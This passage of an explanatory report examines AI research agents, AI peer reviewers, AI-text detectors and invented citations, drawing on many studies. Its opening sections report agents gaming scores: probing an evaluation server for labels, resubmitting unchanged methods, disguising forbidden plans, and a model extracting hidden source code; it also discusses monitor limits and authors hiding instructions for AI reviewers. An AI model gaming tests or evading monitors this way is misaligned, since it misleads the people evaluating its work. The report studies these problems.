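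The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and human researchers 20 percent. The paper's chart of these results compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The best human idea on deception that passed the capability check closed about half of the gap, so the agents still lead, but by much less than the summary suggests.

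An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, had found an even larger gap. It examined how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the performance normally lost under weak supervision, while human researchers recovered 23 percent. The agents took five days and used $18,000 in computing. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

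The summary *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the agents in the study it covers repeatedly gamed the scoring. One guessed the most common answers to mathematics questions, and another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels.

### How often the agents cheated

The August study had more safeguards. Before seeing any result, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which the system then froze. Monitoring models compared this description with the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. After each run, a monitor searched the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, for cheating.

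It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three in its group, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

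The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed tricks it would not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to evade detection. Even at 2.4 percent, a project with 150 attempts would include three or four cases of cheating.

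### One model, three results

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Kirgis and colleagues used to repeat one of their experiments. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

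A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester scores cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and 50 percent (three out of six) if the tester discards the four tasks where the model cheated.

METR's estimates differed by much more:

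| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

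Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of the three estimates puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that published only the highest estimate could have claimed a huge advance. METR considers none of the three robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

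### What the safeguards prevent and what they miss

A held-out test is the best protection against a lucky run. If an agent picks the best of 20 useless variants, that variant has only a 5 percent chance of appearing to work again on fresh data. This holds only if the agent gets one attempt. If it can try 20 different winners on the same held-out test, the chance of at least one false success rises back to 64 percent.

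Stating the metric and dataset in advance prevents an agent from changing them once it has seen the results. The plan also needs to be checked against what the agent did, because Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist-v2 replaced metrics and data that its instructions had specified. A plan that doesn't limit the number of runs still allows the resubmissions that Chen and colleagues found.

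Complete run records show how many attempts preceded a success. They are most trustworthy when the computing system creates them automatically, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. Somebody also has to read the records, and those in Chen and colleagues' study were too long even for their monitoring model to read in one pass.

These safeguards help less when no score captures the purpose of the research. The agents in the August study could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations hid nothing, but its experiments were too narrow to support its conclusions. A held-out benchmark would not have shown which experiments were needed to answer the research question.

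Adding a score for the missing quality may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried this with originality by having agents accept only methods that a language model judged novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

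## Can AI reviewers tell sound papers from unsound ones?

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools such as web search, that writes a review of a paper or gives it a score. It takes minutes and costs little, so it could relieve the shortage of human reviewers. To work as a screen, it has to pass sound papers much more often than unsound ones, which means the multiplier *s*/*f* from earlier has to be well above 1. Few studies report both *s* and *f*. Many measure whether people like the reviews, or whether the scores match those of human reviewers.

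Matching human scores is a weak test of an AI reviewer because human reviewers often disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about 10 percent of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. An AI reviewer could agree with human reviewers as much as they agree with each other and still be unreliable.

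### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that receives a paper's text and a review form in a single request and fills in the form. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same paper can produce a different score. More elaborate systems divide the work into steps and give the model tools.

The largest official trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers between August and November 2025. It received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews.

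The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It first converted each PDF into text, because the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. The model then examined five aspects of the paper in turn: whether the evidence supports the main story, how clear the presentation is, whether the experiments are adequate, whether the mathematics and algorithms are correct, and how significant the work is. It could run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked it against the paper, and revised it. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected those it flagged. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

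The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. The trial could therefore show whether an AI system can write useful comments at this scale, but not whether it can decide which papers to accept. The system was also given only the paper, so it could not have found the stray test images in the classifier paper described earlier.

### What authors and reviewers preferred

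The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine questions. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three questions, respondents found AI reviews more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own, and make unhelpful suggestions. Of the respondents, 54 percent considered the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not.

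These ratings don't measure accuracy, mainly because nobody can report an error that everyone missed. The classifier paper has a bug that its authors don't know about. If an AI review had suggested three good extra experiments but missed the bug, the one fault that mattered, they would probably still have called it thorough.

The comparison was also uneven. Only the human reviews could directly lead to a paper's rejection, through their scores. Authors supplied 65 percent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 percent of the ratings of AI reviews, so the two averages reflect different mixes of authors and other raters. Authors returned only 575 ratings of AI reviews, enough to cover at most one paper in 40, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to answer may not be typical.

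Committee members could compare the AI review with their own reading of the paper. About 47 percent agreed that the review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

In 2026, two other conferences, STOC and ICML, tried a Google tool that gives feedback to authors. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) reports that 92 percent of participants found it helpful, and that 35 percent of authors of theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The second figure is more informative, because an author who spends an hour repairing a gap has presumably confirmed that it exists. But it too leaves out the gaps that the tool missed.

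### Are the criticisms correct?

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The original manuscripts and human reviews were public. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same manuscripts and could search the web and open any submitted code and supplementary files. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

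| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant.

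The design may have helped the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap, but it also encouraged the models to leave out the kind of small points that lower the human percentages. The best human reviewers received more top-category ratings in total, 544 compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. The AI reviewers also had to attach quotations to every criticism, which could raise their scores on the question about evidence.

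According to the scientists' written comments, the AI reviewers' most common mistake was treating normal practice in a field as a fault. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not providing everything needed to repeat the analysis, although CERN experiments normally keep that material internal. AI reviewers also claimed that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution for ignoring a known bias, but an expert pointed to the equation that corrected for it.

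The scientists praised AI reviewers most often for catching statistical and methodological problems, and next most often for checking the code. In several cases the AI reviewer found a bug, data leakage, or a mismatch between the code and the described method. One expert said they did not regularly check code because it would take too long. The praise for code checks fits Luo and colleagues' finding that an AI auditor did much better with code and logs.

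All 82 papers were eventually published, so most were presumably sound. The study can show that a criticism is right, but not that an AI reviewer would treat an unsound paper differently. Almost any paper has five real weaknesses, and an editor needs to know which of them undermine the conclusion.

Kim and colleagues also built an automated version of their test, with a language model in place of the scientists, and used it to test newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 made 39 percent of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 made 27 percent, down from 32 percent for GPT-5.2, though a larger share of its own criticisms were good. When allowed up to 15 criticisms instead of five, in the developers' own reviewing service, GPT-5.4 reached 42 percent. The limit on criticisms evidently made more difference than the model version. These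 results date from May 2026, and later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which judged the papers in *Into the Unknown*, may do better.

### Do AI reviewers notice broken reasoning?

A more direct test of screening is to add an error to a good paper and see whether the review catches it. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant errors in 120 papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, producing 783 altered versions with one error each. The AAAI-26 system pointed out the planted error in 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a single request to a language model, so dividing the review into stages helped a good deal. The system found 76 percent of errors in mathematics, algorithms and similar details, but only 45 percent of errors concerning the paper's significance.

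These figures are probably too optimistic for real errors. When somebody changes one equation in a finished paper, the rest of the paper usually still fits the original equation, so a careful reader can spot the contradiction. The bug in the classifier paper leaves no contradiction in the text, because every number came from the faulty code. The test also did not measure how often the system reported errors that weren't there. The reviews had no scores, so we don't know how much the errors would have counted against the papers.

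Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, looked at the review as a whole. They describe a paper's argument as a chain in which the methods produce results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. A language model broke one link in each altered paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause, claiming an improvement that the experiments had not shown, or weakening a result without changing the conclusion. For comparison, they also made cosmetic edits to the same papers, such as switching to British spelling or moving the tables to the end.

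Dycke and Gurevych used nearly 150 papers to compare AI reviews of versions with and without broken reasoning. They measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the paper's score. An AI reviewer that noticed the broken reasoning should on average have been more critical, but it had no significant effect on the reviews.

This is compatible with the 64 percent at AAAI, because a review can mention a planted error as the eighth of ten complaints and still read much like the review of the intact paper. GPT-5 was also new when Dycke and Gurevych published their study in August 2025. Some of their edits were small enough that a human reviewer might not have changed the paper's score either. In one paper, for example, they lowered a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807. Still, a venue that screens by score needs errors to lower the score, and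 an error buried in a list of complaints will not lower it.

Tests can also use naturally occurring errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of errors that the papers' own authors or a retraction notice had confirmed. Dycke and Gurevych cite it among the studies in which AI systems missed obvious errors. False alarms are hard to count in such a test, because a paper may contain other errors that nobody has recorded, and a model that correctly flags one is marked wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* therefore recommends that experts check what the models flag. Its results describe the models of early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

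### How invented papers fared

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on machine-learning papers that GPT-5 wrote without doing any experiments, making up all the results. Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers, and the study averaged their scores.

The same reviewers also scored 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, and those scores were used to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's own acceptance rate of 32 percent. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 percent of the invented papers, depending on how the writing agent presented its results. At the slightly lower threshold, they accepted between 49 and 82 percent. The widely quoted 82 percent is the highest of twelve results, but even the lowest is bad. If the reviewers pass 32 percent of real submissions and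 67 percent of invented ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a paper is real by about 0.5.

In each version of the experiment, at least one AI reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31 to 52 percent of the papers. But o3, which raised the most concerns, still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26 and 52 percent of the papers it flagged.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication, using 50 invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. When the models did this as part of a full review, the share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57 to 86 percent, but so did the acceptance rate, from 28 to 44 percent. In a second version, the models only checked for fabrication and wrote no review. The table counts a paper as passed if the model did not flag it.

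| Model | Task | Real papers passed | Invented papers passed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and check | 55% | 18% | 3.0 |
| o3 | Check only | 16% | 2% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | Review and check | 92% | 100% | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | Check only | 26% | 36% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and check | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 88% | 76% | 1.2 |

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that detection is barely better than chance is true of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 but not of o3, whose passes did help distinguish real papers from invented ones. The multiplier of 8 is based on a single invented paper that got through, and it required stopping 84 percent of the real papers, which no venue could accept. The multiplier of 3 is more practical, although people would still have to look at 45 percent of the real papers. Newer models may do better still, since o3, the strongest of the three,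 did so much better than the others. The experiment needs repeating with newer models before anyone cites 82 percent to describe today's AI reviewers.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity flag should not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule would ensure that reviewers' concerns affect the decision, but it would not stop invented papers that raise no concerns.

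### Automated acceptance of agents' papers

Research agents usually run experiments, so their papers are a more realistic test than wholly invented ones. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the questions behind eight prize-winning papers from ICML 2025. The agents produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. The automated review system of a conference for AI scientists, which combines three AI reviewers, accepted 10 of the other 37.

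Three experienced human reviewers then read each accepted paper, and most of their ratings fell between borderline reject and reject. According to the study's main text, 59 percent of these reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims, and *RECLAIM* (2026), a later benchmark on reproducing research claims, interprets the figure the same way. The abstract can be read as saying that 59 percent of the accepted papers contained such claims, which is impossible with ten papers. Three reviews for each of the ten papers would make 30, but 59 percent of 30 is not a whole number. The closest fit is 17 reviews out of 29, which would mean that one is missing. Because no paper had more than three reviews, those 17 must cover at least six papers.

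So most of the accepted papers probably had a fault that at least one expert considered serious. However, the reviewers knew that AI systems had written the papers, and according to *RECLAIM*, nobody validated the experiments behind them. No human read the 27 rejected papers, so this study cannot show how many sound papers the system rejected, and Agents4Science had the same gap.

Among the accepted papers, the automated and human overall ratings correlated weakly (0.29), but their soundness ratings correlated strongly (0.77). If this held in a larger sample, a venue could do better by using an AI reviewer's soundness rating and ignoring its overall rating. But the sample had at most ten papers, so both correlations could easily be far from the true values.

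### Why adding AI reviewers does not remove shared errors

MLReplicate and BadScientist both used three AI reviewers per paper, because averaging several scores is a standard way to reduce error. It works only for the part of the error that differs between reviewers. Suppose that each score is the paper's true quality plus two errors. One is the same for every reviewer and has a typical size of *c* points. The other is independent for each reviewer and has a typical size of *e* points. With *M* reviewers:

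typical error of the average = √(*c*² + *e*²/*M*)

If *c* and *e* are both 1 point, a single reviewer is typically off by 1.41 points. Using three reviewers reduces this to 1.15 and ten to 1.05, but adding more can never bring it below 1. If a paper contains invented results that look plausible in print, even a hundred reviewers may all make the same mistake if they read only the text.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially as reviewers are added. Their proof assumes that reviewers err independently, and it defines the right decision as the one that the reviewers' average score would give in the long run. The proof therefore shows that a large panel will settle on its typical opinion, which may be wrong.

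AI reviewers seem to make similar criticisms. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and counted a match when both made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21 percent of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3 percent of pairs from two human reviewers, even though the three AI models came from different companies.

Some of that gap arises because the AI reviews had about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine, and longer lists lower the maximum share of pairs that can match. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25 percent. With nine criticisms each, the maximum is 9 of 81, or 11 percent. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still agreed nearly three times as much as the human reviewers did. Agreeing on a correct criticism is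 not an error, but reviewers who look at the same things are also likely to miss the same things.

*RECLAIM* mentions a case in which language models gave a set of AI-written papers 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave them 3.8. Automated ratings of FARS papers were also well above the human ones. If AI reviewers share an error that inflates every paper's score equally, a venue could correct for it by raising its threshold. A higher threshold would not correct a shared error that favours unsound papers over sound ones, such as overrating impressive results.

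Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel makes more sense than adding three. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from an AI reviewer with criticisms from a human and found that about 5 percent of the pairs matched, little more than when both criticisms came from humans. A second AI reviewer would contribute more if it examined different evidence, such as the code instead of the text.

### What happens when authors write for the reviewer

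The experiments so far used papers whose authors had not seen the AI reviewer's verdict. In practice, authors can check a draft with a similar tool and revise it in response. Wang and colleagues argue that tests with fixed papers can therefore overestimate how reliable AI reviewers will be in use.

If an AI reviewer points out a missing comparison and the author carries it out, the score should rise. The danger is that the score also rises when a revision adds no new evidence. Wang and colleagues cite several controlled studies in which this happened, including work by Yang and colleagues (2026).

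In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems, and had a language model rewrite only the abstracts to please an AI reviewer. The abstract makes up about 3.5 percent of a typical paper. Some new abstracts kept the original meaning, some summarised the paper afresh, and some exaggerated its contribution. They then compared eight AI reviews of each original paper with eight of each new version.

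About 38 percent of papers got a statistically significant score increase from at least one of three kinds of rewording. Chance can explain only part of this, because three tests at the 5 percent threshold would produce false positives in at most 15 percent of papers. Li and colleagues also report that more than 60 percent of papers had some increase, but this is little evidence that rewording works. Even if it had no effect, the best of three new versions would beat the original about three times in four, apart from ties.

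Among the successful papers, the average gain on a 10-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. Gains that small could still change the decision on a paper near the threshold. Soundness scores also rose, although the experiments had not changed. The rewording cost about $1 per paper.

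Both reviewers in the main experiment were small, cheap models without tools for checking code. Better reviewers may be less swayed by exaggeration. The exaggerated abstracts also changed what the paper claimed, so a good reviewer should have lowered their scores. The experiment measured AI scores, but at AAAI-26 the AI reviews had no scores and people made the decisions. Wang and colleagues note that a change in score when the science stays fixed shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but not that a venue's decision would change.

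Keeping the reviewer secret offers limited protection against gaming. The AAAI organisers withheld their exact instructions to the model so that authors could not tailor papers to them. But Li and colleagues found that abstracts written to get favourable reviews from one model often got them from other models too, and also worked with different review instructions. An author who practises on any public AI reviewer may therefore gain an advantage with a private one. A few authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, but venues can forbid such instructions and search for them.

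### Tests a venue can run

A venue can test an AI reviewer on its own papers before using it. The basic test needs three versions of each paper: the original, one with a key result removed or reversed, and one with only the wording changed. The score should fall clearly for the second version and stay about the same for the third. Each version needs several reviews because scores vary from run to run. The papers should also be new, since a model may have seen older papers and their public reviews during training.

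Even if damaged papers score lower on average, the difference can be too small to help with individual papers. Suppose the scores of sound and damaged papers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the venue sets its threshold so that 80 percent of sound papers pass.

| Average drop in score for damaged papers | Damaged papers passed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 71% | 1.1 |
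| 1 point | 44% | 1.8 |
| 2 points | 12% | 6.5 |

With enough papers, a 0.3-point drop would be highly statistically significant, but a screen based on it would be nearly useless. The drop would also be no larger than the gains Li and colleagues got by rewording abstracts, so an author could remove a key result, reword the abstract, and end up with the same score.

Damaging the text tests only whether the reviewer can find contradictions. To test whether it can find faults like the one in the classifier paper, the venue would have to plant a bug in the code, rerun it, and report the wrong numbers consistently throughout the paper. A reviewer that sees only the text will presumably fail this test. If it does, the venue will know that it must collect code, and that a good score from a text-only reviewer is no evidence that a paper is free of such bugs.

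The venue can test for gaming by having a few volunteers revise weak papers with the help of any public AI reviewer, without adding new evidence. If this raises scores by more than removing a key result lowers them, the venue should not use the scores to accept or reject papers. Checking the revised papers with a second AI reviewer helps somewhat. In ScientistTwo, this check showed that the second round of revision made only the reviewer that had guided it more favourable. But a second reviewer will miss any trick that works on both.

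Once the AI reviewer is in use, the random sample that people check in full has to include papers the reviewer would reject, or the venue cannot estimate the reviewer's sensitivity. The venue also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. *RECLAIM* cites an evaluation of one research agent in which the share of its papers judged comparable to the human originals ranged from 14 to 82 percent, depending only on which language model judged them.

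## Does detecting AI-written text help to screen for quality?

Several venues now run software that estimates whether AI wrote a manuscript. The estimate doesn't show whether the authors checked the text or whether the research is sound, though venues often treat it as if it did. A chemist in São Paulo might do excellent research, have a language model translate her paper, and then check every sentence. Another author might write every sentence himself but use references from a chatbot without looking them up. Even if humans wrote and checked every word of the classifier paper described earlier, its result would still be wrong.

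### What a text detector measures

A text detector is usually a statistical model trained on examples to tell AI writing from human writing by its wording. Its only input is the finished text, so its output is a guess about how the authors produced it.

Pangram, a leading commercial detector, splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100 therefore means that every window seems to contain AI text, but AI may not have written the whole paper.

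### The NeurIPS 2026 audit

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 its chairs required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that Pangram, an AI-text detector, gave the maximum score to 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2 percent). A small amount of AI writing might be enough to flag a long window of text, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. They also tested both window settings on ten papers written by ChatGPT.

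| Pangram score | Submissions, default windows | Submissions, 100-word windows | ChatGPT papers, default windows | ChatGPT papers, 100-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 70.5% | 62.3% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 90 or more | 42.7% | 12.7% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100 | 28.2% | 2.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues contrast 28.2 percent with 12.7 percent to show how much the settings matter, but those figures use different thresholds. With the same threshold, the drop is from 42.7 to 12.7 percent or from 28.2 to 2.2 percent, depending on the threshold. Neither drop shows that the higher figure was mostly false alarms, because papers that ChatGPT had written also scored lower with the shorter windows.

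The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4 percent), normally without appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90. Another 79 scored at least 80 and had an author with several solo papers or another rejected submission. The other 22 scored at least 50, and their authors had declared no AI use. The chairs asked the authors of another 123 papers that scored between 80 and 90 for a version history showing that people had developed the content before AI edited it.

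The threshold of 50 is hard on anyone the detector misjudges. An author who truthfully says she used no AI can have her paper rejected at a score of 50 without an appeal, while an author who admits to using AI faces no action below 80.

### False alarms

Pangram's own audits put its false-positive rate at roughly 1 in 10,000, according to the blog post *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026). The NeurIPS chairs cite a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, arXiv would have wrongly flagged about 40 of the papers it received in September 2026.

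The chairs also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed. None scored 50 or higher, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2 percent. In another test, on passages from ten papers, Pangram never flagged text that AI had only proofread or lightly edited.

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate for some authors. If the rate were zero for four fifths of authors and 0.5 percent for the rest, the average would be 0.1 percent. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, warn that detection methods may mistake the language patterns of non-native English speakers, or the formulaic style of some technical fields, for AI writing. He and Bu don't measure how often this happens, and the NeurIPS chairs don't report a separate rate for non-native speakers.

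These writers also have the most reason to ask AI for help with their English, which many venues allow. Wang and colleagues describe a test on about 50,000 peer reviews. Commercial detectors classified some of the reviews as fully AI-generated even though AI had only polished them, which the rules allowed. Someone who wants to hide AI use can avoid being flagged more easily, because rewording the text weakens detection.

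### Asking authors to disclose AI use

A venue can also ask authors whether they used AI. A study by He and Bu examined the policies of 5,114 journals and estimated how much AI-generated text their papers contained between 2021 and mid-2025. About 70 percent of the journals had an AI policy, which nearly always required authors to disclose AI use. AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy.

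That doesn't show that authors broke the rules, because most policies allow AI help with writing. Only 27 journals banned it, too few to show whether a ban works. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some may have been too new to affect published papers.

He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. The search missed anything that authors told editors privately. In early 2025, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate. About two thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70 percent of the journals had such a policy, so the policies seem to have done little to increase disclosure.

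### Why an invented reference is stronger evidence

A language model asked for references without access to search may combine real researchers' names with a plausible title and a well-known journal. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *GhostCite* and found that they invented between 14 and 95 percent of the references they supplied. An editor can check whether a reference exists by searching for it, without guessing who wrote the text, and an author who had looked up the source would have noticed that it was missing. An editor can also see a leftover chatbot remark, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment, which an author who had reread the text would have noticed.

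Either one shows that the authors didn't check part of the paper, whatever their first language, but not that AI wrote the rest or that the results are wrong.

The best-known cases of invented citations come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. It scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 invented citations in 53 of them (1.1 percent), according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). GPTZero's own staff confirmed each case, and the company benefits commercially from such findings. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that ICLR had already hired GPTZero to check submissions.

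The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the citation. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) disputes this defence. It counts a reference as hallucinated if an ordinary reader can't work out which paper it refers to in a reasonable time, even if the author started from a real one. That is a sensible test of whether a reference is useful to readers, but the board is right that a bad reference alone is weak evidence about the experiments.

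### How common are invented references?

Independent audits confirm the problem, but their estimates of its size differ, partly because they count different things. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences for cited titles that nobody could trace. They found at least one in 1.61 percent of papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024. Some of these references appeared before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be responsible for all of them.

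The share of papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. That count includes references to real papers with a substantially wrong list of authors.

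The share of papers with invented references is smaller in biomedicine but growing fast. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, cites an audit of about 2.5 million open-access papers. One paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Software errors can greatly inflate such figures. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 references in survey papers about AI and called 17 percent of them "phantoms". By the study's own breakdown, 78.5 percent of the phantoms were real papers that the software failed to match because it had garbled the PDF text. Only 48 references, 0.9 percent of the total, looked entirely invented.

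In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of references that matched no known work before language models became common. They treated that share as ordinary error and counted only the later excess, so they didn't have to judge single references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a preprint server for social science and law. Most affected papers had only a few untraceable references among many real ones, so the problem isn't confined to a few worthless manuscripts.

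### How ICLR 2026 checked references

Even a fairly accurate reference checker needs human backup, because a paper has many references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested 13 automated checkers in *HALLMARK* and found they wrongly flagged 4 to 70 percent of valid references. The papers Xu and colleagues studied averaged 39 references. If a checker wrongly flags 4 percent of valid references at random, about 80 percent of papers with 39 valid references will get at least one false flag.

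A narrower check produces far fewer flags. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, searched the web as well as academic databases, and got 2,530 flags from 2.2 million references. But only 739 of those flags were correct, and a team of 16 people took about a month to identify them.

ICLR's 2026 rules required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the output. ICLR used text detectors only to decide which papers its area chairs should look at, and rejected a paper only if the chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

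To check references, ICLR used software that searched several databases and the web. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated the title of a non-English paper into English. ICLR (2026) reports that area chairs examined the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference, but authors could appeal.

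The translated titles show that reference checks can also burden authors who work in other languages. But an author can correct a mistaken flag by pointing to the original paper, while someone whose prose merely resembles a chatbot's may have no similar way to prove they wrote it.

Other venues respond differently. ACL, a language-technology conference, rejected more than 100 papers in 2026 after accepting them, because a final check found references to nonexistent work. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis returns such papers to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of bad references. PLOS, another publisher, doesn't automatically call invented references misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

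### arXiv's one-year ban

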